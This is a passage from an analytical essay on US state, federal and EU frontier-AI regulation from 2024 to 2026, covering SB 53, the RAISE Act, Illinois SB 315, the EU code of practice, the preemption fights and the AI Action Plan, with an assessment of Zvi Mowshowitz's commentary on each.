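That version was stronger than SB 53 in several ways. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including any theft of a model's parameters that showed an increased risk of critical harm.

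Opponents said the 72-hour deadline would distract a company during an emergency. Mowshowitz replied that the company would need only two sentences to say that somebody had gained unauthorized access to its model on Tuesday and that it was now more worried about this happening again. He also harshly criticized the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, for calling the bill an eviction notice for New York's 9,000 AI startups. By his count, the bill would affect none of them, because it applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on training computation.

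His account of the bill's reach was sound for 2025, when he thought Grok 3 was probably the only model above 10^26 operations. One of his readers noticed that the bill covered a model only if it passed both the 10^26 threshold and a cost of $100 million, so cheaper computing would exempt increasingly large models over time. An Nvidia H100 chip at a realistic speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour that costs about $140 million, and a fall in price of less than a third would exempt such a model.

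Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported in October that one industry group had spent at least $300,000 that year fighting AI regulation in New York. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite removed most of what had made RAISE stronger than SB 53. The law no longer prohibits unreasonably risky releases, and it caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) welcomed the result because it "harmonizes directly with existing rules", which spares companies a patchwork of different state laws.

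Mowshowitz had relayed a forecast from OpenAI's o3-pro model that gave the bill a 65% chance of becoming law unchanged and a 15% chance of becoming law with negotiated amendments. The bill became law with negotiated amendments.

### Illinois and the "best light-touch bill"

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which CSIS's *Illinois Mandates Third-Party Audits of Frontier Labs and Trump Lifts Export Controls* calls the AI Safety Measures Act. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

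| | SB 1047 (final text) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (as signed) | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 2027 | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Main coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same as SB 53 | Large frontier developers |
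| Published framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Yes |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Liability for unreasonable risk | Duty of reasonable care and a ban on unreasonably risky releases | No new duty | No new duty | No new duty |

SB 1047's largest fines rose with the cost of training, while California and New York now cap fines at fixed amounts that a company with $500 million in revenue could easily afford.

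In 2024 Mowshowitz called SB 1047 the best light-touch bill anyone would ever get. The strongest evidence against him is that Illinois, less than two years after the veto of SB 1047, enacted the audit requirement that California's legislators had dropped from SB 53. If this continues, other states could enact the rest of SB 1047 piece by piece.

So far, none of the later laws has included SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, its ban on unreasonably risky releases or its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down. This also limits what the Illinois audits can achieve, since auditors can only hold developers to existing duties. Mowshowitz's claim therefore still holds for the contents of the bills. But SB 1047 never became law, and SB 53 now binds the largest developers.

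### The EU code of practice

In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat any company that signed the European Union's code of practice as complying with California's rules. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* described this as a free pass for companies that followed looser rules elsewhere. That description is unfair, because the code is stricter than SB 53 in several respects. But the proposal would have left Californians with less information, because most of the documents the code requires go to a regulator, not the public.

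The code is one way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which took effect in stages from 2024. The act puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and further duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the EU threshold and DeepSeek-V3 does not, though the European Commission can also designate models below it.

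Signing the code is voluntary. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the act. The Commission published the code on July 10, 2025, in three chapters. The transparency chapter commits developers to document each model for regulators and for companies that build on it. The copyright chapter commits them to respect websites' instructions to automated data collectors and to handle complaints from rights holders. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers that chapter the clearest account yet of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

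The safety chapter sets out a process:

1. The developer writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
2. For each model, it identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory, and Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires* includes weapons of mass destruction and loss of control among them. The others are cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
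3. It tests the model for these risks, normally with independent evaluators as well as its own staff.
4. It compares the results with limits that it set in its framework, leaving a margin for error. If the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards or hold the model back.
5. It protects the model's parameters against theft and sends the AI Office a report explaining why release is justified.
6. After release, it keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents. The deadlines run from two days, for major disruption of critical infrastructure, to 15 days for some other serious harms.

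The fourth step comes closer to SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases than anything in the later state laws does. The developer sets its own limits but must justify them to a regulator.

Mowshowitz wrote only briefly about the EU code of practice. In March 2024 he had said he could not get through the AI Act, and when the code appeared he noted that he had not analysed it. A week later, in *AI #125*, he called it "surprisingly excellent" and thought it might have "actually useful teeth". He wrote that Anthropic already did much of what was in the safety chapter, and Google and OpenAI somewhat less, but all three would have to improve. For example, they would have to give outside evaluators versions of their models without the usual safeguards, which he thought they could certainly do.

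Mowshowitz relied on highlights from other people, including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped write the code's safety chapter. His view of the code is therefore less well supported than his section-by-section readings of American bills, though others who followed the code more closely reached a similar view. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) argued that the code would give developers a strong incentive to adopt measurably safer practices.

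### Who signed, and what they risk

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

Mowshowitz thought the signatures were underreported, because nearly every important Western developer had accepted outside enforcement of its safety commitments. He was content with xAI's choice, since he considered the safety chapter by far the most important, but found it odd that xAI called the rest unworkable when its main rivals had agreed to it. That is a fair reply on whether companies can comply, but it doesn't settle whether the copyright chapter requires more than the act does. He saw Meta's refusal as further proof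 that the company did not care about safety.

The act applies to Meta even though the company refused to sign the code. The act's duties for new models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a company to withdraw it from the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, which is 300 times California's limit for a single violation. Models released before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

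## The US AI Action Plan and federal preemption of state laws, 2025

In the summer of 2025, Congress came close to making laws such as SB 53 and RAISE unenforceable. On May 22, the House passed a budget bill with a provision that became known as the moratorium. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *House Budget Reconciliation Bill Would Delay State AI Regulation*, the provision would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It applied to existing laws as well as new ones.

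### The moratorium

A budget bill was an attractive place for the moratorium because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, without a filibuster. But the Byrd rule lets senators strike anything that isn't really about the budget. To get around it, the Senate Commerce Committee tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The new version restricted only states that wanted a share of a $500 million fund.

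Opposition to the moratorium came from both parties. Mondaq's *Senate Overwhelmingly Rejects AI Regulation Moratorium* reports that 44 state attorneys general objected in May, warning that states would be unable to act against deepfake scams and discriminatory algorithms. A few Republican senators raised similar concerns and also objected to the loss of states' rights.

One of them, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of artists' voices. At the end of June she agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate. *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* (Andrews) describes a five-year pause with exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. The exceptions covered only laws that put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and EPIC (2025),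 a privacy group, argued that many such laws would fail this test. Blackburn soon backed out and joined Democrats in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 on July 1.

The vote makes the moratorium look less popular than it was. In *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB* (2025), Mowshowitz at first took it as a sign that no senator wanted to be on record supporting the moratorium. Neil Chilson, a policy analyst with whom he often disagrees, explained that the moratorium's opponents had won narrowly, and that Republican leaders had wanted a unanimous vote to reunite their party after the deal collapsed. Mowshowitz believed him and rewrote the ending of his post. Opponents of preemption still cite the count, as Jones did in *Head of US Policy on the White House AI legislative recommendations* (March 2026), but the count is poor evidence of how senators would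 vote on a bill that had a chance of passing.

Mowshowitz's main argument against the moratorium was that Congress should not stop the states from doing a job it had not done itself. He also argued that Congress could wait until a state law caused trouble and then override it, preferably with a federal rule ready to replace it. Supporters talked as though Congress had to block bad state laws in advance, but the moratorium would itself have cancelled laws already in force. The weakness of this argument is that Congress is slow, and companies have to comply with a bad law in the meantime.

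Mowshowitz was pleased with the result but not with the debate. The Republicans who defeated the moratorium talked about large technology companies, children, copyright and bias against conservatives, and hardly anyone mentioned catastrophic risk. Nobody on either side had offered a plan for governing AI in the long term.

### The case for a single national rule

The usual argument for preemption is that fifty sets of rules cost more to follow than one. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* noted that legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. Far fewer become law, and Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* counted nearly 100 state AI laws then in force.

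Dean Ball, who had argued with Mowshowitz over SB 1047, made a stronger case for preemption in June 2026. He accepted that states and cities should decide some questions, such as whether to license robotaxis. But he argued that frontier models are different because companies develop them at great expense and distribute them worldwide, and because their dangers are matters of national security, which is a federal responsibility. When the federal government takes charge of such a subject, it usually overrides state law to make clear who is responsible. One of Mowshowitz's readers added that any significant state rule becomes a national one in practice because of the way the internet works, which would mean that California's legislators are making rules for people in other states who cannot vote them out.

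Mowshowitz does not object to a federal standard, but he replies that people who call for one often try to bar states from having their own, and then want the federal standard to be "do what thou wilt". This was a fair description of the proposals in 2025. In *Friendly Fire*, nomadsvagabonds counted three attempts at preemption by December, none of which offered federal rules to replace the state laws. But Mowshowitz's reply is about what preemption's advocates were offering, and it does not rebut Ball's argument, because Ball wants a real federal law.

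Frontier developers also face a smaller burden than one might expect from the number of bills. A developer that complies with California's law has already done most of what New York's requires. The patchwork argument is stronger for rules on particular uses of AI, such as hiring, because these rules affect many more companies and vary more from state to state.

### What the Action Plan proposed

Three weeks after the Senate vote, the White House published America's AI Action Plan. Ball, who was working there by then, helped to write it. The plan recommends actions to federal agencies and has little legal force of its own. But Trump signed three executive orders alongside it, covering government purchases of AI, permits for data centres and exports of American AI.

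The plan's three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and American leadership in AI diplomacy and security. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Mowshowitz went through nearly every item.

| Pillar | Proposal | Mowshowitz's view |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Fund research on interpretability (how models work internally), on controlling AI systems and on making them robust | Pleasantly surprised to see it at all |
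| Innovation | Buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias" | Risky wording, but the accompanying order made it reasonable |
| Innovation | Consider a state's AI rules when distributing AI-related funds | Depends on which rules count as burdensome |
| Infrastructure | Speed up permits for data centres and make better use of the electricity grid | Good, but with too little new generation |
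| Diplomacy and security | Have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models for national security risks | Excellent, if the tests come before release |
| Diplomacy and security | Enforce chip export controls more strictly, perhaps by verifying where chips are, and close loopholes | "Bravo" |
| Diplomacy and security | Require screening at federally funded labs and help DNA synthesis companies spot malicious customers | Very helpful, though nowhere near sufficient |

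The procurement order required language models bought by the government to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and it named diversity programmes as an example of dogma. Mowshowitz doubted that the White House had thought this through, because models trained on the internet tend to come out slightly left of centre even when nobody intends it. But a company could satisfy the neutrality rule by disclosing its model's instructions, specifications or test results, and he predicted that the order would not change what the government bought.

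Mowshowitz was more worried about how the plan would treat state laws. It promised not to interfere with "prudent" ones, and he would have been happy if it targeted only rules on algorithmic discrimination or obstacles to building data centres. But "burdensome" could also be read to cover any law that imposed any cost on anyone. Trump's remarks at the launch suggested this broader reading, since he called for a single federal standard and said that one state could not be allowed to hold up the industry.

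Mowshowitz judged the plan helpful but insufficient, and thought its omissions were a bigger problem than its contents. It never mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, or the possibility of losing control of such a system. It promoted nuclear and geothermal power but ignored solar, and it proposed training programmes for skilled workers while the administration was making it harder for skilled immigrants to come. He blamed the wider administration for the gaps on energy and immigration, since the plan's drafters had no power over either.

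### The objection on LessWrong

Mowshowitz also publishes his posts on LessWrong, where many readers share his fears about AI. One reader there called the plan close to the worst policy work they had ever seen. The plan opened by declaring a race for global dominance in AI and promising that victory would bring "a new golden age of human flourishing". The reader compared praising its better provisions to praising a plan to triple the nuclear arsenal because it also paid for iodine tablets.

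Mowshowitz argued that a plan with little legal force influences events mainly because officials learn from it what the president wants. He argued that they will interpret its vague provisions to fit those wishes and drop any that get in the way.

The two also disagreed about the provisions themselves. Mowshowitz wanted a bigger push to build chip factories in America. His critic thought this was among the worst ideas in the plan, because the best hope for a future agreement to slow down AI development is that few places can make advanced chips.

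Mowshowitz answered that the rhetoric was terrible but better than he had expected, and that he could hardly imagine a better plan from this administration. The critic replied that this was different from calling it a good plan, as Mowshowitz had done. A few days later, after the two had talked, Mowshowitz conceded in his weekly post that he should have put more emphasis on how bad the rhetoric and the administration's general direction were. He also worried that officials would take praise for the proposals as praise for the race. He did not change his view of the proposals.

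Another reader thought even this was a mistake, arguing that many people already comment on Trump's rhetoric, while few can work out what a plan directs agencies to do and which parts deserve support. That explains well why people read Mowshowitz, but it doesn't answer the critic, because a plan's instructions matter only if agencies follow them.

### What happened to the provisions

US export controls on AI chips loosened over 2025, much as Mowshowitz would have expected. Nvidia had been selling China the H20, a chip with deliberately reduced performance. The administration restricted those sales in April but soon relented. The *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) reports that on December 8 Trump announced Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67* puts the H200's processing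 power at roughly six times the H20's.

Mowshowitz had opposed even the H20 sales, and had called the plan's section on export controls a pleasant surprise because it conflicted with those sales. So he had not counted on the administration to tighten controls. But he rated the section's text highly, and within five months the president made a decision that contradicted it. The plan's push to export American technology, which Mowshowitz had found confused, matched later events better than the section on export controls did.

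His forecast about procurement was closer. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models, so the paperwork did change. A much larger change in federal buying came in February 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump called Anthropic "woke", but he did not base his decision on the procurement order. Mowshowitz was roughly right about the order, but it was a poor guide to how the government would treat a company it disliked.

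The record on testing is mixed. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft all submitted models to CAISI for security testing. In his review of the plan, Mowshowitz had asked how the government would ensure that it tested models before release. Trump's June 2026 order on early access to advanced models addressed this, but gave the central role to the National Security Agency instead of CAISI.

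In *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that CAISI should run the tests rather than a spy agency, which would put its own needs first. He also disliked the secrecy and the order's exclusive focus on hacking. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) cast some doubt on whether the government could do the work at all, reporting that the administration had gutted its own security teams and that critics saw the order as performative.

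Mowshowitz supported the order anyway, since he thought the alternative was nothing. But he dismissed its statement that it created no licensing requirement, and called the system "de facto mandatory" because no major developer would dare refuse the president. He had read SB 1047 differently in 2024, when he assured a worried reader that courts would hold California to the bill's wording. The two cases do differ, since a company can challenge a fine in court but can do little about an unwritten threat. Still, his reading of the order brings him closer to Ball's view that a law's effects depend on who enforces it. Ball thought the order was a mistake and feared that it would lead to licensing.

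### Preemption after the plan

When he reviewed the plan, Mowshowitz wrote that he saw signs of a real threat to state laws, "but not primarily due to the plan". Republicans in Congress made the next attempt at preemption on November 20, 2025, when they tried to add it to the must-pass annual defence bill, as LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* (2025) recounts. They failed, and on December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead.

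A president cannot cancel a state law, as Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025) points out. The order instead told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws. States with such laws could lose some of their remaining federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state ones.

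This partly supports what Mowshowitz wrote. Congress had tried preemption before the plan, and Trump would probably have tried it again without it. But the plan had already proposed using federal money to pressure the states, so it contributed more to the threat than Mowshowitz acknowledged.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, predicted that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts". LawAI noted that the Constitution limits states' power to burden interstate commerce. A state could not, for example, impose heavy duties on developers elsewhere while exempting its own. LawAI expected the best-known state laws on frontier models to survive challenges on these grounds because they don't favor in-state developers.

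The first real case began in April 2026, when xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk uses of AI. The Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that companies could prevent unequal outcomes only by taking race, sex and religion into account. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI* describes this as the first time the federal government had moved to invalidate a state AI law. In May, before any ruling, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, due to take effect in January 2027. The dispute over what remains was still in court in October.

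Supporters of preemption can count Colorado as a success, though the state's AI law had been in trouble for two years before the suit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favours preemption, thinks lawsuits are not enough, because each one can challenge only one law, which the plaintiff must prove unconstitutional. It also notes that the Justice Department relied on xAI to bring the case and would find it harder to sue alone.

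ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states were increasingly passing AI laws despite federal opposition, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the next month. A federal court has blocked parts of a Montana law on election deepfakes, but SB 53 remains in force.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page framework for a national law that would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* said the framework gave few details. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) was more favourable. It described a consensus since the moratorium fight that preemption should come only with a national framework, which is close to what Mowshowitz had asked for. It also argued that the White House had begun to supply such a framework.

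Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, followed with a proposal in the House in June. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that it would also put existing federal AI programmes into law, so it offered more than the moratorium had. Trahan has called for the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and submit to outside audits. If a federal law included those duties, Mowshowitz's complaint about empty standards would no longer apply.

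However, the proposal's scope is a problem for him. It would override state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 mainly regulate development, while Colorado's law covers how companies use AI. Congress could therefore suspend the state rules Mowshowitz values most and keep many that he considers useless against extinction. Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how strong the federal duties are.

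The White House wanted a law by the end of 2026, but Congress had not passed one by early December. The November midterm elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue, but think the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight.
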